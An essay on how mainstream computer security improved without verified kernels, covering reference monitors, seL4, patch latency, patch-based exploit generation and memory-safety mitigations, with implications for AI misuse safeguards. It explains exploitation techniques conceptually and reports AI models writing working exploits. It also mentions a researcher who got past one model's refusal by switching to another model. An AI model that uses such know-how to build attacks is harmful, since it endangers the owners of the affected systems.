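# How mainstream computer security improved without verified kernels, and what that implies for AI

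## Verified kernels and why commercial computing went without them

Computer security is the effort to keep a computer doing only what its owner permits, even when someone is trying to subvert it. In the 1970s and 1980s, several of the field's leading researchers held that finding and fixing holes one at a time could never achieve this, and that it required a small operating-system core mathematically proved correct. Commercial computing went ahead without one. Today's phones, browsers and servers run on huge systems that nobody has proved correct, but the better ones are much harder to break into than earlier systems were. AI companies now depend on layered, unproved safeguards to stop people from misusing their models, and it is an open question whether those safeguards can improve in the same way.

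A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner forbids. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know of before a fix is available. Defense in depth means using several layers of protection so that one failure does not let an attacker through. A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause serious harm, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past those safeguards.

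### The case against penetrate and patch

The argument for proof came out of the US Air Force, which wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same shared computers, for users with different clearances. It asked a panel of specialists what that would take. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's view that commercial operating systems could not withstand a hostile user who already had an account, and that adding protection afterwards would not help. The Air Force already had "tiger teams", groups of experts who attack a system with its owner's permission, and every team the panel knew of had broken in. But Anderson thought that a team's failure to break in would leave the system's security unknown, because the outcome depends so heavily on who is on the team.

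Paul Karger and Roger Schell, two Air Force officers, spent over a year attacking Multics, a time-sharing system that was probably the most secure commercial product of its day. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), they concluded that testers can show that vulnerabilities exist but can never prove that none remain, and that Multics had a fundamental design weakness that patches could not fix.

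Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described what his teams had found on several machines. One IBM computer protected sensitive procurement files with secret passwords, but when the team asked for the password file by name, the computer printed it. Multics was better because it checked each request before carrying it out, but a user could change the request between the check and the execution. Honeywell, the manufacturer, corrected all the implementation flaws the team had reported and released a new model, but the team broke into it through a flaw the corrections had introduced.

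Schell called this cycle the "penetrate and patch treadmill" and gave several reasons why it would not make systems secure. New testers kept finding new holes after earlier teams had found all they could. The holes came from ordinary oversights in difficult design work, so the fixes were likely to contain oversights too. The designer also has to find every hole, while the enemy needs only one. Schell worried about deliberately planted flaws as well. His team had slipped a trap door of fewer than ten instructions into the master copy of Multics, a program of about 100,000 instructions, and Honeywell could not find it even when told that it existed and how it worked. Karger and Schell (2002) add in *Thirty Years Later* that a copy of one such trap door reached a machine in the Pentagon through Honeywell's normal distribution, and that it was found about a year after their report, during a security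 audit at General Motors.

The critique is still right that failed attacks, however many, cannot prove a system secure. Its empirical claim, that repairing flaws yields little security for the effort, is weaker. The evidence comes from a handful of systems from one decade, whose designers had mostly never considered a hostile user, and the people reporting it wanted funding for a different approach. The standard was also resistance to a foreign intelligence service, which is right for nuclear targeting plans but very demanding for a payroll system. Even Karger and Schell acknowledged in 2002 that penetration testing finds some kinds of flaws worth repairing.

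### What a security kernel was supposed to do

Existing systems were hard to secure partly because of their size. Almost all of an operating system's code at the time ran with full privileges and could read or change anything in memory, so a mistake anywhere in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Anderson estimated that a typical system had 100,000 instructions or more and saw no practical way to validate them all.

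The panel's remedy was to gather the security decisions into one small component, which it called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

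- It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the monitor, its checks are worthless.
- It must run on every access. Any program that bypasses the monitor becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, which Anderson equated with being small enough to prove correct.

GCOS III, the operating system on many of the Air Force's Honeywell machines, failed all three. Most of it ran with memory checking switched off, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and tiger teams had repeatedly taken it over.

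A security kernel is the hardware and software that implements a reference monitor. Its builders would first write the access rules as a mathematical model and prove that no permitted sequence of operations could leak protected information. They would then design each kernel function to match one in the model, and show that the match held at every stage, down to the code. Schell describes a typical kernel as ten to twenty small routines that all other software must call to reach any information.

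A proof that a kernel enforces its access rules gives a much stronger guarantee than testing can. If the proof is right and the kernel follows the model, the rules hold for every program that anyone could run on top, including attacks the designers never imagined. They hold even if the rest of the operating system is full of bugs or contains planted trap doors.

However, Anderson noted that the concept assumes that the hardware works, that someone guards the building and the communication lines, and that the system has correctly identified its users. Because of that last assumption, a thief with a valid password would pass every check.

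### The Orange Book and the market that never formed

The Air Force stopped the work in August 1976. By Schell's account, it had spent $8 million, and a full prototype would have cost about $10 million more over four years. He rejected the hope that industry would solve the problem by itself. He pointed out that the military could not sue the KGB, whereas companies could rely on the law to deter attackers and compensate for losses.

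The kernel idea survived in a purchasing standard, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the US Department of Defense published in 1983. Known as the Orange Book after its cover, it ranked systems in classes from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In the C classes, users controlled access to their own files. The B classes added labels such as "secret" that users could not override. Class A1 required essentially the same functions as B3, plus a formal specification of the design and a proof that it agreed with the security model. A1 was awkward to sell because a buyer who moved up from B3 got better evidence of security but hardly any new features.

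Even that evidence took a lot of work to produce. *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)* (Perrine, 2002) describes an attempt to build a secure foundation for Unix, which Ford Aerospace began in 1978. The Unix kernel of the time had about 10,000 lines of code and 48 system calls, the requests that a program can make of the kernel, and the team judged this far too big to verify. They specified a smaller kernel with 32 calls, but still had to split the specification into five pieces before the theorem prover could handle it with a lot of human help. They verified only the specification, not the running code. KSOS went into service guarding gateways between military networks. Its successor for Digital's VAX computers ended in September 1988, along with many other defence security projects, shortly after the first user logged in.

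Digital Equipment Corporation, which made the VAX, had a more commercial plan. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a kernel designed to earn an A1 rating while still running Digital's two standard operating systems and their applications. The kernel was a virtual-machine monitor, a thin layer of software that divides one physical computer into several simulated ones. Each simulated VAX ran an ordinary operating system, and only the layer underneath had to be trustworthy. This answered one of the obvious objections to secure systems, that they don't run the software people want.

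Digital cancelled the product anyway, in 1990. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) counts the reasons for the cancellation among the project's main lessons. (Steve Lipner had also sat on the 1972 panel.) The obstacles were largely commercial: high cost, long delay, missing features, few buyers, and US export rules that hindered foreign sales. These probably made each other worse. Every change to a verified system can break part of the proof, so new features come slowly, and a product that falls behind its unverified rivals attracts fewer customers to share the cost.

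Who was to blame is still in dispute. Karger and Schell took the VAX kernel as evidence that the technology worked, and pointed to GEMSOS, a kernel for ordinary Intel-type processors that did earn an A1 certificate. They wrote that vendors said the market would not pay for high assurance, while customers said nobody had ever offered them the choice. They thought it unthinkable that another thirty years, until 2032, could pass without either horrific disasters or wide adoption of the technology. Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013), a reply to Schell by a fellow panelist at a security conference, argues that the so-called bug-free software of the 1980s was really software that was too hard to patch, and that its owners kept it safe with physical security, restricted connections and procedures. That seems a fair description of many military installations. It also identifies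 a real drawback of proof, because a system that is slow to change is slow to repair when an assumption turns out to be false.

### seL4

Verifying a kernel's code is nonetheless possible, as the seL4 proof showed in 2009. Earlier kernel proofs had stopped at the design because the tools could not cope with real code. In *OS Verification — Now!* (2005), Tuch, Klein and Heiser argued that the tools were now good enough for this. They had tried their method on about 5% of L4, a very small kernel already in industrial use. That took 1.5 person-years, and they estimated 20 person-years for the whole kernel of roughly 10,000 lines. Four years later, Klein, Heiser and their colleagues published the finished proof for seL4, a new member of the L4 family, and the effort was close to the estimate. In a review of twenty years of L4 kernels, Heiser and Elphinstone describe it as the first complete formal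 verification of an operating-system kernel's implementation.

seL4 has about 9,000 lines of code. It manages to be so small because it is a microkernel: it keeps only the most basic functions, such as memory protection and message passing, and leaves file systems, network software and device drivers to ordinary programs outside it. The proof establishes that the kernel's source code does what its specification prescribes, in every case.

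A verified kernel can still fail in several ways. Klein's *Operating System Verification* lists four sources of error: people can make mistakes when translating the requirements, the design or the physical system into formal logic, and the proof itself can be wrong, though mechanical checking makes that unlikely. A proof about source code also relies on the compiler and linker that turn the code into a running program, and on the hardware, boot-loader and firmware. The proof does not cover applications running on the kernel, so a vulnerable application remains vulnerable on seL4, although the damage should stay inside the boundaries that the kernel enforces.

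Scale is the other limit. By 2018 Linux had about 26 million lines of code, close to 3,000 times as many as seL4. At seL4's rate, verifying all of it would take around 58,000 person-years, and even that is optimistic, since Klein warns that effort can grow faster than size. AI-assisted verification may reduce the effort, but in the decades when companies were deciding how to build commercial systems, proving a mainstream operating system correct was never feasible. The realistic alternative was to rebuild the system around a small kernel.

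### Would a verified kernel have helped?

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, tried to measure what that rebuilding would have achieved. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that the standard public scoring system rated critical as of late 2017, and imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions built on seL4. The imagined system ran a security-critical application that needed a network connection, file storage and a display. For each flaw, they assessed what an attacker could still do to that application. Two of them scored every flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little information to classify, which left 112.

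| Effect of moving to a microkernel | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the microkernel structure alone | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the kernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only disable one service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

A verified microkernel would have eliminated 40% of the flaws, and nearly all the rest would have dropped below critical. In one example from the first row, a subtraction in a wireless driver could give a negative result, which made Linux copy a huge amount of an attacker's data into kernel memory. On a microkernel, the driver is a separate program with few privileges, so the same bug gives the attacker control of the driver and little else. One flaw that would have stayed critical was in a phone's touchscreen driver and let an attacker rewrite the boot software. The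 attacker then controls the machine before the kernel starts, so the kernel's proof no longer applies.

These figures should be discounted somewhat. Heiser helped to create seL4, so people who build such kernels were judging how well such kernels would do, knowing which answer favoured them. They scored a hypothetical system whose application has no bugs of its own and is written to distrust the services it uses, for example by encrypting its files. They acknowledge that most present applications are not like that. Nearly two-thirds of the flaws carry identifiers from 2016 or 2017, so the sample reflects what people were finding in Linux in those two years more than it reflects Linux's whole history. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, which does not account for any of these problems.

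Proof by itself accounts for only 12 of the 112 flaws (second row), which may be the most interesting result in the table. Most of the benefit comes from splitting the system into pieces with few privileges, and designers can do a good deal of that without proving anything.

Tony Hoare, who helped to found program verification with his 1969 logic for reasoning about programs, expected for years that unreliable code would severely limit what anyone could build. When it didn't, he asked in a 1996 paper how software got so reliable without proof. He answered that programmers had done what other engineers do. They managed and reviewed their designs strictly, tested against likely faults, over-engineered by adding checks that should never be needed, and kept removing errors from products already in wide use. He thought formal methods had played only a small direct part, but credited them with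 supplying many of the concepts behind good practice.

Hoare was writing about reliability, and security is harder in one respect. Ordinary users run into the common errors first and report them, so developers fix the errors that cause the most trouble. An attacker looks for the rare error that no user has hit, and can exploit it before anyone else knows it exists.

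## Patching: delivering fixes faster than attackers can use them

Once such an error is reported, the developer can often write a fix in days. But the fix protects a machine only after it is installed, and attackers can study it in the meantime. Schell's critique of penetrate and patch was mostly about whether testers could ever find all the flaws. For commercial systems, how quickly fixes reach users has probably mattered about as much.

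### The life of one flaw

On August 11, 2026, Sapphire Livingstone reported a vulnerability in Cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. A web server should hand out files from one folder only. In a file path, ".." means "go up one folder", so the server has to remove any ".." that would lead outside. According to OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), Cohttp did this before decoding the request, so an attacker could get the ".." past this step by writing each slash as "%2f". Decoding then turned the request into a path to, for example, the machine's password file.

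| Stage | Dates | What attackers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reported the flaw | Until August 10 | Anyone who finds it has a zero-day |
| Maintainers know privately | August 11–13 | The same, and a leak would help them |
| Maintainers publish a proposed fix | August 14–19 | Read the flaw off the fix, while users have no release to install |
| Maintainers release version 6.3.0 | August 20 | Attack every server that still runs an older version |
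| Operators upgrade, one by one | No fixed end | Attack the stragglers |

The third stage is awkward because OCaml's maintainers work in the open so that other programmers can check a fix, and this also exposed the flaw to attackers six days before the release. In an account quoted by Willison (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helped write the Cohttp fix, says his website was receiving probes with encoded ".." sequences within about ten minutes of a patch going up for discussion. Willison doesn't name the flaw, but the maintainer, the month and the type of attack all match. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated watchers were monitoring public code. He was used to having a few days before such probes began.

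Patch latency is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given machine. For Cohttp, that period began on August 20, when the fix was released. Server operators have to rebuild their servers with the new version, and some won't hear about the problem for months. Some devices never get updates, so their patch latency is infinite.

### From worms to silent updates

Around 2000, almost all computers were patched very slowly. Microsoft published a fix when it was ready, and the owner of each machine usually had to hear about it, download it and install it. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help, made the danger of this delay obvious. In July 2001, Code Red infected about 359,000 web servers in under 14 hours, a month after Microsoft had released the patch. In January 2003, Slammer infected most of the vulnerable database servers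 on the internet within ten minutes, six months after the patch for the flaw it exploited. Many victims didn't know they were running the database software, because another product had installed it. Blaster followed in August 2003, 26 days after the relevant patch.

In January 2002, after the Code Red worm, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo telling them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The company then stopped Windows development for about two months to train programmers and review code. That may well have reduced the number of new flaws, but it couldn't protect machines already in use, and a year later the Slammer worm infected Microsoft's own network.

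In October 2003, Microsoft began releasing its fixes together on the second Tuesday of each month, soon known as Patch Tuesday. Companies test updates before installing them, since an update can break software they depend on, and a fixed date let them schedule staff for the testing. But a finished fix can wait weeks for release, and attackers also know when to expect new fixes to study. Microsoft sometimes releases a fix early if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The bigger change for home users came in 2004, when Microsoft used a major update to Windows XP to press people to turn on automatic updating.

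Google's Chrome browser, launched in 2008, went further by updating without asking the user. It checked for a new version every few hours, downloaded it in the background and switched to it at the next restart. Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich measured the effect in *Why Silent Updates Boost Web Browser Security* (2009). Browsers send their version number when they request a page, so the two researchers used Google's web server logs to count each version's daily users. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the new version, compared with 85% for Firefox, which asked users before installing, and 53% for Safari, which relied on Apple's general updater. For Opera, which made users download and install the whole browser again, it was only 24%.

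One of the two authors worked for the company with the best result, and Chrome's early users may have been unusually keen on new software. But these factors seem unlikely to explain a gap between 97% and 24%. The mechanism is also simple, since each decision an updater leaves to the user is a chance to postpone the update.

Silent updating has its own risks. Whoever controls the update channel can run code on every machine that trusts it, which is how a copy of Karger and Schell's trap door reached the Pentagon in the 1970s. In 2020, attackers hid a back door in updates from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. Mistakes also spread through updates. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

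Partly for this reason, large organisations still test many updates and install them by hand, and they are slow to do so. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days for the rest. Moody's, the credit-rating company, based these figures on February 2026 data on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Known exploitation speeds up patching by only 20 days, which is a little surprising.

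### Why a fix gives the flaw away

A patch changes little besides the faulty code, so comparing the old and new versions shows where the fault was. If the new version rejects any file name longer than 256 characters, an attacker can guess that longer names did something bad in the old one. Even when a vendor keeps its source code secret, attackers can use tools to compare the finished programs it ships. Often the vendor also has to tell people about the flaw. The announcement *Cohttp 6.3.0 released* includes the encoded sequence that triggered the flaw, which helps attackers as much as it helps operators work out whether they are at risk.

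Brumley, Poosankam, Song and Zheng (2008) automated this step in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Compare the old and new programs and find checks on input that exist only in the new one.
2. Work out, as a mathematical formula, which inputs would reach the new check and fail it.
3. Give the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints.
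4. Run the old program on the result and watch for a crash or another sign of a successful attack.

Brumley and colleagues tried this on five Microsoft programs with patches from Windows Update, and got working exploits for all five, generally within minutes. The sample was small, and the method works better on patches that add a check than on patches that redesign something. Some of the exploits only crashed the program, which is much less useful to an attacker than taking it over. Even so, the results led them to criticise the way vendors distributed patches. If an update takes a day or more to reach everyone, an attacker who gets it in the first hour can attack those still waiting. They suggested sending everybody the patch in encrypted form and then releasing the short key to everyone at once. However, this would also give everyone a faulty patch at the same moment, which conflicts with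 the usual practice of trying an update on a small group first.

Skilled people could already do this comparison by hand. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, examined about 11,000 exploits in a public database and found that half had appeared within a month after the patch. AI makes the comparison easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in its September report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation. According to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, the group's researchers thought that attackers might find it easier to have AI compare patches and software versions than to look for new zero-days. In one of their examples, a first group of attackers was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within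 four days of disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week.

Madhavapeddy's experience in August suggests that attackers may not even need the patch. He gave his own AI agents a rough idea of what the flaw was about, and they found it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier 2026) quotes him as saying that he "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available". Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did it. He had some advantages, since he maintains OCaml software and knew the rumour was true. But a rumour greatly narrows the search, because the agent can assume that a flaw exists and look for it only in the file-handling code.

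This is bad for embargoes, the agreements under which everyone who knows of a flaw keeps quiet until the fix is ready. A long embargo involves more people and gives them more time to reveal the flaw by mistake. In October 2026, news of flaws in PHP, the language behind a large part of the web, leaked while several security firms were preparing to disclose them. The first of the flaws had been kept secret since August 19. After the leak, one of the firms mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. According to an account Willison quotes, the video revealed little but helped others develop exploits sooner.

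### Time to exploit

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, has the best-known measure of how fast attackers exploit flaws. It averages the time from the patch to the first known exploitation, across all the flaws it knows attackers have used. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the earlier figures, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the last two.

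| Year of the flaws | Average days from patch to first exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

The average can be negative because a zero-day, a flaw exploited before its patch is released, counts as a negative number of days. If attackers first exploit seven of ten flaws 16 days before the patch and the other three 14 days after it, the average is (42 − 112) / 10 = −7 days, even though three of the flaws were patched before anyone attacked them.

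Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, rightly takes the −7 to mean that exploitation routinely happens before a patch exists. But the measure counts only the first attacker, and fast patching can still protect customers from later ones. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before there was a patch, and at least three more exploited it afterward. A customer who installed the patch at once was safe from the later groups, unless an earlier one was already inside.

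The measure includes only flaws that someone caught attackers using, and CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that the date of first use is often unknown, or known only to the nearest month or quarter. Defenders have also become better at detecting zero-days, which lowers the average even if attackers behave as before. In 2023, 97 of the 138 flaws in the sample were zero-days. This was a higher share than in earlier years and probably explains some of the drop from 32 days to 5.

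To measure the race between patching and attacking, it is more useful to count only flaws that attackers first used after the patch. In 2023, attackers used 12% of these within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. In earlier years, at least a quarter had taken more than six months. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports more recent figures from Rapid7, another security company. In the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws, and the average time from disclosure to exploitation was three days. Rapid7 counts from disclosure rather than the patch, so its figures don't continue Mandiant's series, but both suggest that attackers are exploiting flaws sooner.

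Of the flaws from 2023 for which someone had published an exploit or a demonstration, 72% had no known use in real attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. How quickly attackers use a flaw depends heavily on how hard it is to exploit. They quickly automated an exploit for an easy flaw in a WordPress payment plug-in. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's network devices, even though it had received more attention, because they first had to defeat several other protections.

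It's less clear how much of the speed has come from AI so far. In the same quarter, attackers used AI in their operations in only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 followed, and humans still chose the targets. But this is changing quickly. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November, Google and Mandiant had found an AI framework that exploited patched flaws with no human input.

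### How much faster installation helps

Suppose the share of machines without a fix halves every *h* days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). On day 5, 89% of machines are still exposed if *h* is 30, but only 18% are if *h* is 2.

| Unpatched share halves every | Exposed on day 1 | Day 5 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 71% | 18% | under 0.01% |
| 4 days | 84% | 42% | 0.6% |
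| 30 days | 98% | 89% | 50% |
| 87 days | 99% | 96% | 79% |

The 2-day and 30-day rows are invented. The 4-day row is close to what Chrome achieved in 2009 (97% updated in three weeks), and the 87-day row uses Moody's median for exploited flaws. A single halving time can't fully describe real patching, because some machines update within hours and others hardly ever do.

An organisation can become less secure without changing anything if attackers get faster, so a monthly patching routine that was tolerable in 2018 is now a bad one. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 30 days, 23% would still be exposed on day 63, Mandiant's average time-to-exploit for 2018–19. On day 5, the average for 2023, 89% would still be exposed.

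The first column shows that even very fast delivery leaves most machines exposed on the first day. All of them are exposed until a fix exists. Patching also addresses only part of the problem. Exploits were the most common way in, used in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, but most of the rest involved methods such as deceptive phone calls, stolen credentials and earlier break-ins, which no patch would have stopped.

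### The patch load of 2026

In May 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). According to Computer Weekly, he said that vendors had for years put off fixing weaknesses in their products and that skilled people with AI could now exploit these at scale. He expected a "forced correction" across all types of software.

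Microsoft released a record number of security fixes in June, then more than three times as many in July, when it released 622 on a single day, according to The Record's *Microsoft smashes Patch Tuesday record for second successive month*. Krebs on Security (2026) put the July release at "at least 570", so totals vary by source. Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes in October and 1,093 in November. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) compares this with about 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft attributes the increase to AI that helps it find and fix flaws.

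Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one monthly update, so a thousand fixes don't require a thousand installations. But a bigger update changes more code, which gives it more ways to break something, and a company that finds a problem generally can't leave out just the fix that caused it. IT departments also have to work out which flaws are urgent. That was easier in November than the size of the release suggested. *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers were known to be exploiting only one of the 1,093 flaws, and that US federal agencies had until the end of the month to patch it.

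KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws up to the end of November, 4.7 times the figure for 2025, but only 21 were marked as exploited, compared with 23 the year before. Across all vendors, however, Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in the whole of 2025. So exploitation has risen, but far more slowly than the number of fixes. Some of those fixes must have removed flaws that attackers would otherwise have found with the same tools, though nobody can say how many.

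Patching depends on people, whose capacity can't grow as fast as that of the software that finds the flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found. Small projects can't hire on that scale. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then over 40 in a single month, about three-quarters of which needed attention. GitHub used to take two or three days to assign the catalogue numbers that companies use to match fixes to flaws. By August it was taking three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood was releasing fixes without the numbers.

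Then, within about a week in mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. Hendrix and Faler took the cluster as a sign that the rush to patch was causing outages. That is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence because all five run huge systems that sometimes fail for other reasons.

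## Exploit mitigations: making bugs harder to use

Patching can only remove a flaw that somebody has found. An exploit mitigation leaves the bug in place but makes it harder to exploit, so it gives some protection even against bugs nobody has reported. Most mitigations target memory-safety bugs, errors that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. These are common in C and C++ programs because those languages don't check that a write stays inside the space reserved for it.

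### How an overflow gives an attacker control

The textbook case is the stack buffer overflow. While a function runs, it keeps its temporary data in an area of memory called the stack. The stack also holds the function's return address, the location of the instruction that the processor should run next when the function finishes. Suppose a function reserves a 16-byte buffer for a user's name, and the return address occupies the next eight bytes. If the function copies the name without checking its length, the last eight bytes of a 24-byte name overwrite the return address. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to the location those bytes specify. In the simplest attack, the attacker enters a "name" that begins with machine instructions and ends with the buffer's own address, so the processor runs those instructions with all the program's privileges.

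*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a buffer overflow in FreeBSD, a free Unix-like operating system. Its file-sharing server copied part of each incoming message into a 128-byte buffer on the stack, starting 32 bytes in. That left room for 96 bytes, but the only length check allowed 400, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes past the end. Nobody noticed the bug for 17 years, until Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit that gave full control of the machine to anyone who could reach the server over the internet.

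### From canaries to memory tags

Engineers added the main mitigations over about two decades, mostly because attackers had got around the earlier ones.

A stack canary is a secret random number placed between a buffer and the return address. The function checks the number just before it returns, and the program stops if it has changed. An overflow that runs straight through memory has to overwrite the canary before it reaches the return address. The check adds a few instructions to each function, so compilers often include it only in functions that look risky. In one FreeBSD vulnerability, the compiler was set to protect functions with arrays of characters, but the vulnerable buffer was an array of integers, so the function had no canary. An attacker may also be able to read the canary first and write the same value back. Stack canaries also don't protect the heap, the area of memory for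 data that outlives a single function.

Non-executable memory blocks the next step of the simple attack, in which the processor runs instructions the attacker supplied. The operating system marks each region of memory as writable or executable but not both. This adds almost no overhead on a modern processor, but programs that generate code as they run, such as the JavaScript engines in browsers, need exceptions.

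Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. In return-oriented programming, the attacker finds short fragments of the program that each end in a return instruction, and fills the stack with a list of their addresses. Each fragment does one small job, such as loading a number, then returns to the next one on the list. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit chained 20 fragments to add the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in as administrator. The chain took over 1,000 bytes and only 200 would fit, so the model split it across six messages. Attackers targeting operating-system kernels also responded by redirecting the kernel to code in an ordinary program's memory (Pomonis et al., 2019).

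An attacker who reuses code already in memory has to know its address, so operating systems began loading programs at random addresses. If 16 bits of an address are unknown, a guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham et al., 2004) describes an attack that broke into a web server on a 32-bit Linux system in 216 seconds on average. The server replaced each crashed process with a copy that had the same layout, so the attacker could rule out addresses one by one. With 16 unknown bits, that takes 32,768 guesses on average, or about 150 a second. Choosing a new layout after every crash would only have doubled the average number of guesses.

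A 64-bit address has plenty of bits to randomize, unlike a 32-bit address. At 150 guesses a second, finding 28 unknown bits would take about ten days and cause 134 million crashes, and finding 40 would take more than a century. Attackers on 64-bit systems therefore look for a second bug that leaks an address. Randomization usually moves a whole library by the same amount, so one leaked address reveals the library's other addresses. Attackers can also overwrite only the end of an address. The last 12 bits typically stay fixed, so an attacker who replaces the last 16 has only four to guess, a one in 16 chance.

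Randomization adds little overhead, but it only helps where it is enabled, and FreeBSD did not randomize its kernel's location. By 2015, OpenBSD, a related system, had made canaries, non-executable memory and randomization impossible to disable, which forced developers to fix incompatible programs.

Control-flow integrity restricts where a program can jump. The compiler works out the permitted destinations for each jump, and the program checks the destination before jumping. A related measure, the shadow stack, keeps a protected second copy of every return address and compares the two. The checks typically slow a program by a few percent. Looser checks slow it less but permit more destinations. An attacker can still combine permitted jumps, or change the program's data without altering its path, for example by overwriting the field that records whether a user is an administrator.

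Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes a January 2026 test of GPT-5.2 against these defenses. The model was asked to write a file by exploiting QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, with randomization, non-executable memory, control-flow integrity, a shadow stack and a sandbox switched on. It succeeded by chaining seven function calls through the routine that the standard C library runs when a program exits. This worked partly because the control-flow checks covered only QuickJS itself.

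Pointer authentication, which Apple introduced in its phone chips in 2018, protects stored addresses, known as pointers. The processor fills the unused bits of a 64-bit pointer with a short signature computed from the address and a secret key. It checks the signature before using the pointer, so an attacker who overwrites the address must also forge the signature. This needs new hardware and an extra instruction for each signing and check, and it doesn't protect ordinary data. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025), the first version also had a timing weakness. Processors run some instructions early, guessing that they will be needed, and the time this took could reveal a correct signature without causing a crash.

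The measures described so far mostly limit what an attacker can do after corrupting memory. Memory tagging tries to stop the corruption. In the design that the chip company Arm published in 2019, every 16 bytes of memory carry a four-bit tag, and a pointer has to carry the same tag to reach them. Neighbouring pieces of memory get different tags, so an overflow from one into the next causes a mismatch and the program crashes. The system also changes the tag when it reuses a piece of memory, so tagging catches use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. The tags take up about 3% of memory, and checking them takes time. With only 16 possible tags, a random guess is right one time in 16. Tagging also misses overflows between fields inside the same piece of memory, because the fields share a tag.

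### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple launched in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, is probably the strongest set of mitigations in any mass-market device. It covers the kernel and more than 70 system processes.

Apple's memory allocation software keeps data of different types in separate regions, which makes it harder for an attacker to get one kind of data treated as another. Within each region, an improved form of memory tagging separates the smaller items. Arm's original design lets a chip report a tag mismatch slightly late, which gives the attacker a brief chance to act, but Apple's chips check every access before it goes through. Apple also added protections to keep the tags secret, including against the kind of timing attack that had affected its pointer signatures. Researchers had already used such an attack to defeat memory tagging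 on Google's Pixel phones.

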